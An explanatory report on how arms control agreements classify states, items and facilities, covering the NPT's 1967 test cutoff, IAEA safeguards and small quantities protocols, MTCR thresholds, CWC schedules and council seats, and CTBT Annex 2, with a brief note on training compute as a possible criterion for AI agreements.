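# Capability and input criteria in nuclear, missile and chemical arms control

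## What a classification criterion does in an arms control agreement

Arms control agreements limit who may hold, make or sell certain weapons and the materials that go into them. Each agreement has a classification criterion, a test for deciding which duties apply to which states, items, materials or factories. The results can look strange to an outsider. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a profile by the American non-proliferation group NTI, estimates that Israel has around 90 nuclear weapons, yet Israel is not a nuclear-weapon State under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A factory that makes 31 tonnes of phosgene in a year must report through its government to an international inspectorate, even if all of it is for plastics.

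Under Article IX of the NPT, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, a nuclear-weapon State is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lists phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, among the chemicals for which a government must declare each site that produces more than 30 tonnes a year. In each case the drafters cared about something hard to establish (who can fight a nuclear war, who might be making poison gas) and chose a criterion based on facts that an official can look up.

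### What to classify and what to measure

A drafter must decide whether a criterion will classify states, items such as missiles, materials such as plutonium, activities such as exporting a chemical, or facilities. The NPT classifies states, and a state's obligations depend on its class. A nuclear-weapon State promises in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states get them. A non-nuclear-weapon State promises in Article II not to make or acquire any, and in Article III to accept international checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Article VI binds both to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The CWC bans chemical weapons for all its members, and its criteria classify chemicals and plant sites rather than states.

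The other choice is what to measure. An input criterion measures what a maker needs to produce a weapon, such as kilograms of plutonium. A capability criterion measures what an item can do, such as how far a rocket can fly with a given load. An event criterion depends on whether something happened, such as a nuclear test before a certain date. A purpose criterion depends on how someone intends to use an item, whatever its quantity or type.

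Any of these measurements can be applied to any object. A treaty could classify states by the plutonium they hold, or factories by their past activity. The CWC classifies factories by past activity as well as by tonnage. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, requires states to declare every site that has made certain listed chemicals for weapons at any time since 1 January 1946.

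### Four regimes

The NPT is a treaty that legally binds its parties. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The James Martin Center's list of parties, dated July 2022, has 191 names, with China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States marked as nuclear-weapon States. The list includes North Korea, even though it announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Iranian members of parliament were debating leaving the treaty in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

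Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency applies them under binding agreements with individual states, and the NPT obliges every non-nuclear-weapon State to conclude one. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

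The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is much looser. Seven industrialised countries set it up in 1987 to coordinate their controls on missile exports, and it now has 35 members, not including China. It describes itself as an informal political understanding with no legally binding obligations and no provisions for verification. Each member applies the common guidelines through its own export law, and no member can veto another's sale, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

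The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is also legally binding and has been in force since 29 April 1997. The Arms Control Association counts 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the parties' declarations and sends inspectors.

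| Regime | What it classifies | What it measures | Kind of criterion | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | States | A nuclear explosion before 1 January 1967 | Event | Which set of duties a state has |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material | Kilograms or tonnes, by type of material | Input | How much inspectors must be able to detect |
| MTCR, Category I | Rockets and unmanned aircraft | Ability to carry 500 kg at least 300 km | Capability | Partners presume that they will refuse the export |
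| CWC, definition of a chemical weapon | Toxic chemicals and their precursors | Intended use | Purpose | Prohibition |
| CWC, Schedule 3 | Plant sites | Tonnes of a listed chemical made in a year | Input | Declaration above 30 tonnes, possible inspection above 200 |

The CWC takes up two rows because it uses two kinds of criterion for two jobs. Under the definitions the OPCW publishes, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, determine which rules on declarations, inspections and transfers to other states apply to a listed chemical. A nerve agent that is on none of the lists is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it for use as one.

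Since 2003 the MTCR guidelines have similarly required partners to control exports of unlisted items that a buyer may intend for delivering weapons of mass destruction. This purpose criterion covers, at least on paper, the gaps left by a numerical threshold.

Article III of the NPT covers all nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon State's peaceful activities, so the kilogram figures in the safeguards row do not exempt small amounts. The IAEA uses those figures to set the goal for its inspections.

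### Proxies and errors

Most of these measurements are proxies, measurable quantities that drafters use in place of the danger they care about. For example, a site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals can receive OPCW inspectors even if it has never handled a poison. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms expecting a visit, says such plants are inspected because they are versatile and could make toxic chemicals. No one can measure versatility directly, so the criterion uses tonnage instead.

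A proxy can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the criterion catches. A sounding rocket, which carries scientific instruments to high altitude, falls into the MTCR's Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the presumption against exporting it holds "regardless of the purpose of the export". This is defensible because a buyer could turn the same rocket into a missile, so the partners may prefer to refuse some honest customers. A false negative is a dangerous case that the criterion misses. The obvious example is Israel, which falls outside the class of nuclear-weapon States. Whether its exclusion is an error depends on the criterion's purpose, which may have been to keep the class of recognised nuclear powers closed to later arrivals.

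Moving a threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other. If the CWC's parties lowered the Schedule 3 reporting and inspection thresholds to catch smaller covert producers, they would also bring in many more innocent plants, and inspections are limited. The annex caps the combined number of inspections a state can receive each year at Schedule 3 sites and ordinary chemical plants at three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 100 declared sites can therefore receive at most 8 inspections a year and a state with 400 at most 20, so the maximum falls from 8 per hundred sites to 5. Adding harmless plants to the list makes it slightly less likely that inspectors will visit a plant that is violating the treaty.

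An agreement on artificial intelligence would need the same terms and a few more. Training compute, a possible input criterion, is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A tier is a class of states with the same obligations under an agreement. The NPT, for example, has two tiers.

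### Five questions for judging a criterion

These questions apply equally to draft criteria and to those already in force. A criterion that does well on one question often does worse on another. For example, a criterion based on intended purpose tracks the danger about as closely as a drafter can manage, but inspectors cannot observe purpose.

1. Does the measured thing limit the danger? It does if a state that has everything else still cannot build the weapon without it. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium come close to this. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", and the current figure for plutonium is 8 kg. The agency's standard inspection criteria rest on the premise that it cannot rule out a state's having the other skills and equipment.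 That is a pessimistic premise, but it lets inspectors concentrate on the one ingredient they can weigh. A tonnage of phosgene limits much less. A site that makes 29 tonnes stays below the line for declaring sites, and 29 tonnes is a great deal of poison gas.

2. Does that link hold over time? The NPT's date cannot move with events, so a state that first tests a weapon today stays in the same class as one with no nuclear industry at all. The MTCR shows a slower kind of drift. Its founders had nuclear warheads in mind, and in 1992 the partners widened its aim to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which need not weigh anything like 500 kg. Category II does cover other complete missiles with a range of 300 km whatever their payload, though under milder restrictions. The strictest controls still sit at a payload that suits the original worry better than the added one.

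3. Can outsiders observe it? A large explosion is hard to hide, while a capability can sit behind a wall. When American inspectors visited Israel's reactor at Dimona in the 1960s, Israeli officials walled off the elevator to the underground plant that produced plutonium for bombs, and the inspectors never found it. That account comes from a 2024 Israeli documentary, by way of Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. The CWC's inspectors have more to go on than a guided tour. They can take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals, and they may see production records where the inspected state agrees. The MTCR has nothing comparable, and a partner that doubts another's reading of a missile's range can only raise it in consultations.

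4. How cheap is it to stay just under the line? Take a firm that needs 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. It could make 25 tonnes at each of two sites, and neither site would reach the 30-tonne line. The price is a second plant, which would put off most businesses and might not put off a government with a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's answer to the equivalent trick with nuclear material is to count over time. Its glossary has a term, protracted diversion, for removing material in small amounts that add up to a significant quantity between one full stocktaking and the next, and inspectors compare the books across the whole period to find it. Under an event criterion the cheapest route is to build the weapon and skip the event. A state that does so gives up some certainty that its design works.

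5. Who can change the line? Amending the NPT takes a majority of all its parties, and that majority must include every nuclear-weapon State and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five can therefore block a new definition of the class it belongs to. MTCR decisions need the consensus of all 35 partners, which sounds just as rigid. Yet in July 2020 the United States began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 km an hour as Category II, partly to sell more of them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) records. It reinterpreted the guidelines and left their wording alone, and partners apply them at their own discretion anyway. The IAEA's 8 kg is nowhere in the NPT. The agency's glossary gives it in a table of values "currently in use", so revising the number would not require reopening the treaty.

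## Classifying states by a past event: the nuclear test rule of the NPT

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon State in Article IX(3), among its closing formalities, in a paragraph about how many ratifications would bring the treaty into force. The state must have "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon State, as NTI's *NPT Tutorial* explains.

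### The wording

Under the phrase "manufactured and exploded", a state must have done both to qualify. A state that has built a bomb without testing it does not qualify, and neither does one that sets off a bomb it got from somebody else. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, points out a loophole that would let a state that had secretly tested a device before 1967 reveal the test later and claim nuclear-weapon-state status. Shaker, who was in Egypt's delegation to the talks, treats this as hypothetical, and no state has tried it.

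The phrase "or other nuclear explosive device" covers peaceful explosions. In the 1960s some governments hoped to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear charges, and Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to build their own. The United States argued, in the State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), that the technology was "essentially indistinguishable" from that of weapons. Brazil proposed amendments, including one to the definition, but only India sympathised. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a New Delhi think tank's study of Indian government papers, cites a note of April 1968 in which M.A. Husain, one of India's negotiators, privately called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives scientifically untenable.

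The phrase "or other nuclear explosive device" made no practical difference in the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon State, because all five states that qualified had tested weapons. It matters in Article II, which uses similar words to bar non-nuclear-weapon States that have joined the treaty from making or acquiring such devices, even for peaceful purposes. India, which had not joined, exploded a device it called peaceful in May 1974.

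The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. The United States left a blank for a definition in its draft of March 1966 and never filled it. American officials later told the Senate that the term meant bombs and warheads, not the missiles or aircraft that carry them, and according to Shaker the Soviet Union raised no objection. A criterion based on an event can work despite this vagueness better than most criteria can, because nobody has to decide whether a half-assembled device is a weapon if all that matters is whether it exploded.

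The United States and the Soviet Union proposed the date on 24 August 1967, almost eight months after it had passed, so no government could rush a test to meet it.

### How the drafters arrived at a test

The negotiators met in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. They started with capability criteria. The first American draft, in August 1965, defined a "nuclear State" as any state "possessing independent power to use nuclear weapons" on a date left blank. The Soviet draft of that September referred to parties "possessing nuclear weapons", with no definition and no date. In March 1966 the Americans switched to states "controlling nuclear weapons". They also adopted an Indian suggestion to change the label to "nuclear-weapon State", because "non-nuclear" did not fit a country that had reactors but no bombs.

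Shaker reports that Britain found two faults in the Soviet wording. It set no date, so a government could put off ratifying until it had built its own bomb. A state with custody of another state's weapons would also count as possessing them, which might change its classification.

The identical drafts that the superpowers tabled on 24 August 1967 removed both problems by classifying states according to whether they had set off a nuclear explosion before a cutoff date. The State Department told other governments that the aim was to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon States. Under this definition, a state that later built a bomb would not gain that status under the treaty, though no definition could stop it from building one. The department justified the cutoff date by citing a UN General Assembly resolution of late 1966, which had given governments some warning by appealing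 to all states to refrain from anything conducive to proliferation during the talks.

The test rule had at least one rival. In April 1967 D.G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that the best criterion was a state's decision to make or otherwise acquire a nuclear explosive. This would identify the danger earlier than a test does, but officials would be left arguing about what a cabinet had decided in private, and a government with a secret weapons programme would be very unlikely to tell them.

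### What the status changes

The definition also limits Article I's ban on helping others to make a bomb. The ban covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon States, so one nuclear-weapon State may help another. India's delegate, V.C. Trivedi, raised this gap a month after the draft appeared and suggested that it might be an oversight, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). The treaty still contains the gap. American law allowed help with weapon design to certain allies, and by 1980, when Shaker wrote, only Britain had received it.

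Article III imposes inspections on non-nuclear-weapon States and also restricts exports to them. Under its second paragraph, every party promises not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon State unless the material comes under safeguards. The wording does not limit this to states that have joined the treaty, so India's class under the NPT affects the terms on which parties may sell it uranium, even though India has never signed.

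Article VI, the promise to negotiate towards disarmament, was added late. The August 1967 draft, the first to define a nuclear-weapon state, had only a declaration of intent on disarmament in its preamble, so nuclear-weapon states would have had few firm duties beyond not spreading their weapons. Mexico was the first government to ask for a separate disarmament article, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents on the talks.

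### Status and capability, state by state

The accession dates in this table are from the list of parties in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book. Much of the rest comes from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

| State | Nuclear weapons | First test | Position under the NPT | Does status match capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
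| United States | Yes | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon State, ratified 1970 | Yes |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | Yes | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon State, ratified 1970 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon State, ratified 1968 | Yes |
| France | Yes | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon State, joined 1992 | Yes |
| China | Yes | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon State, joined 1992 | Yes |
| India | Yes | 1974 | Outside the treaty; non-nuclear-weapon State by definition | **No** |
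| Pakistan | Yes | 1998 | Outside the treaty; non-nuclear-weapon State by definition | **No** |
| Israel | Yes, unacknowledged; able to build a device since about 1967 | None acknowledged | Outside the treaty; non-nuclear-weapon State by definition | **No** |
| South Africa | Six devices, dismantled before it joined | None | Non-nuclear-weapon State, joined July 1991 | **No** while it had the devices; yes since |
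| North Korea | Yes | 2006 | Joined 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon State; announced withdrawal 2003 | **No** |
| Ukraine after 1991 | Soviet warheads on its territory, since removed | None of its own | Non-nuclear-weapon State, joined December 1994 | **No** at first; yes since |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, but the treaty defines only five of them as nuclear-weapon States. The definition excluded at most one state that had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and it now excludes four. If the definition kept its test requirement but had no closing date, India, Pakistan and North Korea would qualify, but Israel still would not.

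The definition could also misclassify a state without nuclear weapons as a nuclear-weapon State, though it hasn't so far because all five recognised states still have their weapons. If Britain scrapped every warhead, it would remain a nuclear-weapon State, with no duty under Article III to accept inspections, because it exploded a bomb in 1952.

North Korea is a non-nuclear-weapon State under the NPT's definition whether or not it is still a party to the treaty. A state must give three months' notice to leave. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it that June with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and only had to wait out the remaining day. Whether a state can resume a suspended notice period in this way is still in dispute. If North Korea is still a party, it is in breach of Article II, and if it has left, it has no obligations under the treaty.

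Article IX(3) does not specify who inherits the status of a nuclear-weapon State that breaks up. American officials had considered the opposite case, in which states merge. Firmage (1969), in *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk telling senators that a new federated European state could succeed to the nuclear status of one of its former components. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia kept the Soviet place in the treaty, and the list of parties still shows Russia with the Soviet dates of signature and ratification. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had Soviet weapons on their soil. They settled their status in a separate agreement, the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, by undertaking to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon States. If the drafters had kept the Soviet wording of 1965, which had no cutoff date, Ukraine could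 have argued that it possessed nuclear weapons and so counted as a nuclear-weapon State, a problem close to the custody problem that Britain had spotted.

### Why a test and not possession

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide because it shakes the ground and, in the open air, scatters radioactive debris. On 25 May 2009, the day of a North Korean nuclear test, a South Korean meteorological official showed reporters the spike in seismic activity.

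In 1967, outsiders had no comparable way to establish possession. The inspections that the NPT requires did not exist yet, and no later system has made hidden warheads easy to count. The Arms Control Association can date Israel's ability to build a device only to "circa 1967". If the definition had required manufacture alone, Israel's classification might have depended on what happened inside a closed plant in the last few months of 1966, which nobody outside Israel could have proved. South Africa's arsenal was no easier to establish. Its government admitted to the six devices in 1993, two years after it joined the treaty, when the devices no longer existed.

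During the negotiations, Brazil's delegate pointed out that a test was a weak criterion because, at the existing level of technology, a country could manufacture nuclear weapons without setting off an explosion. Brazil was arguing for its right to peaceful explosions and so had reason to play down the importance of testing, but Israel and South Africa later showed that the delegate was right. Article IX(3) does not distinguish a state with an untested arsenal from one with no weapons programme.

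The rule also does not account for how close a state is to building a nuclear weapon. National Security Archive documents show that, before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA estimates that nearly 30 states are capable of developing nuclear weapons.

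### The case for a closing date

Because the NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states is closed, its criterion has been easier to administer than most in arms control. Since 1967 no agency has had to examine an applicant's evidence or decide whether a small or failed explosion counts, and the parties have never had to vote on adding a state to the list.

The better argument for a cutoff date is that without one, a state could free itself from compulsory inspections and gain a veto over amendments by exploding a bomb. The treaty would then have rewarded the proliferation it exists to prevent. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested after the cutoff, and none gained nuclear-weapon-state status.

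Denying states the status also disadvantaged them, at least for a while. Weiss's *India and the NPT* describes decades in which India was shut out of nuclear-related trade, which significantly slowed its nuclear power programme. The restrictions eased in 2008, when the main exporting countries exempted India from their usual conditions, but the exemption did not make India a nuclear-weapon State under the NPT.

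It is harder to show that the date held down the number of nuclear powers. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had incentives to develop nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive counts only five that did so after the treaty, far fewer than many people had feared. They include Israel and South Africa, which has since given up its weapons. But governments also faced inspections and American pressure in those years, and some scholars think domestic concerns mattered more than the treaty. The closing date probably helped by making it clear that the treaty would not recognize any more nuclear-weapon states, but nobody knows how much.

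### The case against

One objection to the date is that it makes an existing inequality between states permanent. Trivedi told the committee in September 1967 that the draft licensed the nuclear powers to go on producing weapons and prohibited only unarmed states from making them. India wanted a treaty with a single class, in which every party would undertake to make no more nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Romania's delegate warned that without accompanying disarmament measures the treaty would "legalize the division of the world" into nuclear and non-nuclear states.

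France and China both objected to the treaty and stayed out until 1992, even though they had tested in time to be nuclear-weapon States. France said in an embassy note, quoted in Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, that the draft sanctioned the supremacy of some countries over the rest. China called the treaty discriminatory.

India's motives were more mixed than its speeches suggested. The papers that IDSA studied show that by April 1968 the government had decided not to sign and was working out how to present the decision. Officials were to keep criticising the treaty's treatment of disarmament and to describe any improvement as inadequate. One of India's interests was keeping open the option of a bomb. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi privately told a Canadian diplomat much the same, citing China and Pakistan as the reasons.

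The complaint is still valid. China tested a little over two years before the cut-off and India a little over seven years after it, and the treaty permanently puts them in different classes. The timing has very little to do with how dangerous either arsenal is. The classification will also last longer than some of the original signatories expected. The 1968 text guaranteed the treaty for only 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, although many developing countries worried that this would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever.

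A more practical objection is that nuclear-armed states that missed the cutoff date have no workable way to join the treaty. ISSI (2014), a Pakistani research institute, notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea cannot join as nuclear-weapon States because of the date, and will not join as non-nuclear-weapon States because they would have to disarm first. Shaker foresaw this problem, since the treaty has no third category. South Africa did disarm and join, but its government was preparing for the end of apartheid rule, and nobody has found a way to repeat its disarmament elsewhere.

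The definition denies privileges to the states it was meant to penalise, but it also leaves them free of the treaty's duties. India, Pakistan and Israel have never made the Article I promise not to pass on a bomb, or the Article III promise to sell nuclear equipment only under safeguards. In the 1980s Iran began secretly acquiring uranium-enrichment technology from suppliers in Pakistan, and Pakistan, as a non-party, had no obligation under the NPT to stop them.

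Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate in Geneva, saw early on that two classes might be too few. She distinguished four groups: the superpowers, other states with some nuclear weapons, states that could build them, and states that plainly could not. She doubted that one treaty could fit them all. A class for states that acquired nuclear weapons later could at least have bound them not to share weapons or sell unsafeguarded technology. But a state could have entered this class by building a bomb. To avoid rewarding states for doing so, the drafters would have had to give the class the duties of a nuclear-weapon State and none of the privileges, and it is not obvious why India or Israel would have accepted those terms.

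## Classifying states by their nuclear or chemical industry

Alva Myrdal's four groups depended on what a state could build and what it had exploded. The NPT has no similar groups, but some other agreements classify states by their reactors, nuclear material or chemical plants. Depending on the agreement, a state's class determines whether a treaty needs its consent, whether it gets a seat on a governing body, or whether it is exempt from most inspections.

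### The 44 states that must ratify the Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it is still not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

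Each of the 44 states met two conditions. It belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, on 18 June 1996 and formally took part in that year's session. It also appeared in the IAEA's April 1996 list of the world's power reactors or its December 1995 list of research reactors.

A reactor is only a rough sign that a state could make a bomb, since it implies some trained staff and perhaps a source of plutonium. Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru are in Annex 2 because of research reactors, so the treaty needs their ratification to enter into force, just as it needs that of the United States. But the reactor criterion also covered India, Israel and Pakistan without calling them nuclear powers. This was useful in Israel's case because it has never acknowledged its weapons.

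Nine of the 44 Annex 2 states have not ratified the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, but India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications, 35 of them from Annex 2 states. The number of holdouts rose from eight to nine in November 2023, when Russia revoked its ratification. In September 2025, the ratifying states met at the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT to discuss how to bring the treaty into force sooner. The conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) acknowledges that the prospect "remains unclear".

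The list stays the same when states build or close reactors. The United Arab Emirates is not on it, although it started its first power reactor in 2020, and a listed state that shut every reactor would remain. Parties can amend the treaty only after it enters into force, so they cannot use an amendment to remove a state that refuses to ratify.

Each state on the list can block the treaty's entry into force, but has no extra duties. A government therefore has a reason to withhold ratification if it wants to keep the option of testing or hopes for something in return. It also has less reason to ratify before the others do. If Egypt ratified tomorrow, the treaty still could not enter into force until eight other states had ratified it.

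### IAEA Board seats for the "most advanced"

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors runs much of the agency's business between annual meetings of the General Conference, which includes all member states. Article VI of the IAEA Statute reserves seats for the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". That technology includes producing source materials, mainly natural uranium and thorium. The article also divides the world into eight areas and gives a seat to the most advanced member in any area that has none of the ten. These rules currently fill 13 seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms.

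The outgoing Board chooses the 13 each year, at least 60 days before the General Conference, and they serve for one year. The Statute does not define "most advanced" or specify what data the Board should use.

Governments noticed the problem before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, recounts that Egypt wanted countries claiming superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Others argued over what should count, and tended to prefer measures on which they did well. Belgium, a leading uranium producer in 1956 through its colony in the Congo, said producers should have seats as a right. By 1969 it had lost the Congo, and it proposed counting nuclear generating capacity and work on nuclear fuel. In 1977 the United States wanted financial contributions to count alongside technology and geography. Niger replied that it would be absurd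 if the regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard.

Spain came closest to a measurable rule. In 1982 it proposed giving these seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, based on information the agency had verified. The number of seats would have grown with the agency's membership. Developing countries largely ignored the proposal because they were asking for more elected seats.

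In 1988, a working group compared six ways of dividing the Board's seats among areas: by number of members, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium and thorium production, and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. An expert group that started work in 1995 got fairly broad support for a set of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. The Board's chair proposed using the criteria as non-binding guidelines, in a larger package that the members never accepted.

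The vague wording has favoured incumbents, who help choose the next holders of these seats and can choose themselves. All ten states that held these seats in 1957 held them again in 1973, when an enlargement also brought in Italy and West Germany. In 1969 the United States described the Board as having "11 de facto permanent members".

The Board can still remove a state from its seat. In 1977 it gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of objections to apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry. There were no agreed data for applying the criterion, so South Africa had little evidence to cite in an appeal.

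When China joined the agency in 1984, the Board unanimously and without discussion recommended an amendment raising the number of globally most advanced members from nine to ten. China took its seat that year, six years before the amendment came into force. The General Conference approved a wider enlargement, to 43 seats, in 1999, but it has not come into force. By 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed, according to Mayhew.

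A seat brings a vote on the agency's decisions and, for a party to the NPT, a veto over amendments to that treaty. A government seems very unlikely to build a reactor to get a seat. Governments are more likely to argue about the criterion, since incumbents have reason to keep it vague and outsiders have reason to push for whatever measure would let them in.

### Chemical Weapons Convention seats for the largest industries

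Article VIII of the CWC uses a more specific test for the Executive Council, which oversees how the convention works. The Council has 41 members with two-year terms, and 16 of its seats are reserved for states with large chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Seats for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
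| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | 0 |

The states in each region choose their candidates, and the conference of all the parties elects them. The region is supposed to identify its largest industries from "internationally reported and published data". This is better than the IAEA's wording because an outsider can at least look the figures up. It does not specify whether to compare sales, tonnes or numbers of plants, which could produce different rankings. The article also allows a region to set the data aside, because the states with the largest industries get the seats only "as a rule" and each region must take "other regional factors" into account.

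Russia lost its seat on the Council in November 2023, for the first time in the organisation's history. Four Eastern European states competed for three seats, and Russia received the fewest votes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). Russia was then in the second year of its full-scale war with Ukraine, one of the other candidates.

The region had two seats to fill the following year but could not agree on two candidates, as Russia's ambassador complained to the state news agency TASS. All the parties therefore decided in a contested vote, and Russia lost again. Before the 2025 vote, the ambassador told TASS that Russia met all the criteria and had 37 per cent of the OPCW-inspected chemical plants in Eastern Europe. Russia got 51 votes, against 122 for Slovenia and 107 for Slovakia, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive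 Council seat*. In November 2026 Russia got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, its fourth defeat in a row, as the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

Russia's 37 per cent is its share of inspected plants rather than a measure of its industry's size, but Russia would probably rank first in the region by output as well. Between 2021 and 2023, other governments' attitudes towards Russia changed, and the words "as a rule" left them free to act on those attitudes. Russia's industry did not shrink enough over that period to explain the result.

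Russia must still declare its plants and admit inspectors, although it lost its vote on the Council that oversees them when it lost its seat. A state in this position gains more from finding allies than from publishing better production figures. It also cannot easily get the rule tightened, because the parties may review the Council's composition only after chemical weapons and the plants that made them have been destroyed, and only if a majority of the Council's members ask for a review.

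### Exemptions for states with very little nuclear material

The IAEA also has a rule to avoid sending inspectors to states with almost nothing to inspect. A small quantities protocol, added to a state's safeguards agreement, suspends most of the usual reporting and inspections.

The limits are in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the NPT. A state may have no more than:

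- 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium;
- 10 tonnes in total of natural uranium and of depleted uranium with more than 0.5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction;
- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium at or below 0.5 per cent;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

The first limit adjusts for how useful the uranium would be in a weapon. At an enrichment of 20 per cent or more, a state multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so 2 kg of uranium enriched to 50 per cent counts as 1 kg. Below 20 per cent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. For typical power-reactor fuel at 5 per cent, the multiplier is 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125, so 80 kg of the fuel counts as 1 kg. A large power reactor holds tens of tonnes of such fuel, so its owner would exceed the limit with the first delivery. For plutonium, the limit is an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity.

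The original protocol's second condition was that the state had no nuclear material in a nuclear facility, such as a reactor. A government could therefore build an entire reactor and remain exempt until it brought in the fuel. It did not have to send the agency an initial report of the material it held, and the agency had no routine right to check.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new text. Under that text, a state loses the exemption as soon as it decides to build a facility. Even while exempt, it must report its material and accept inspections if the agency asks for them.

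Under both versions, the suspended parts of a state's safeguards agreement apply automatically, without a vote, once the state passes a limit or breaks the other condition. In practice, somebody has to know that this has happened, which usually depends on the state reporting it. This dependence was a serious fault in the original text, because that text suspended the inspections that could have shown whether a state still qualified.

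Each state that already had a protocol had to agree to the Board's new text before it applied, and 15 were still using the original text at the end of 2024. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether those states are keeping their material in peaceful use, which puts some pressure on them to switch.

### Saudi Arabia's move to full safeguards

Saudi Arabia was subject to the original text, which Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University, attributes to its limited nuclear material and activities. The kingdom was also building a small research reactor in Riyadh and planning a nuclear power plant. Under the original text, it could stay exempt until it fuelled the research reactor, whereas the 2005 text would have ended the exemption when it decided to build the reactor.

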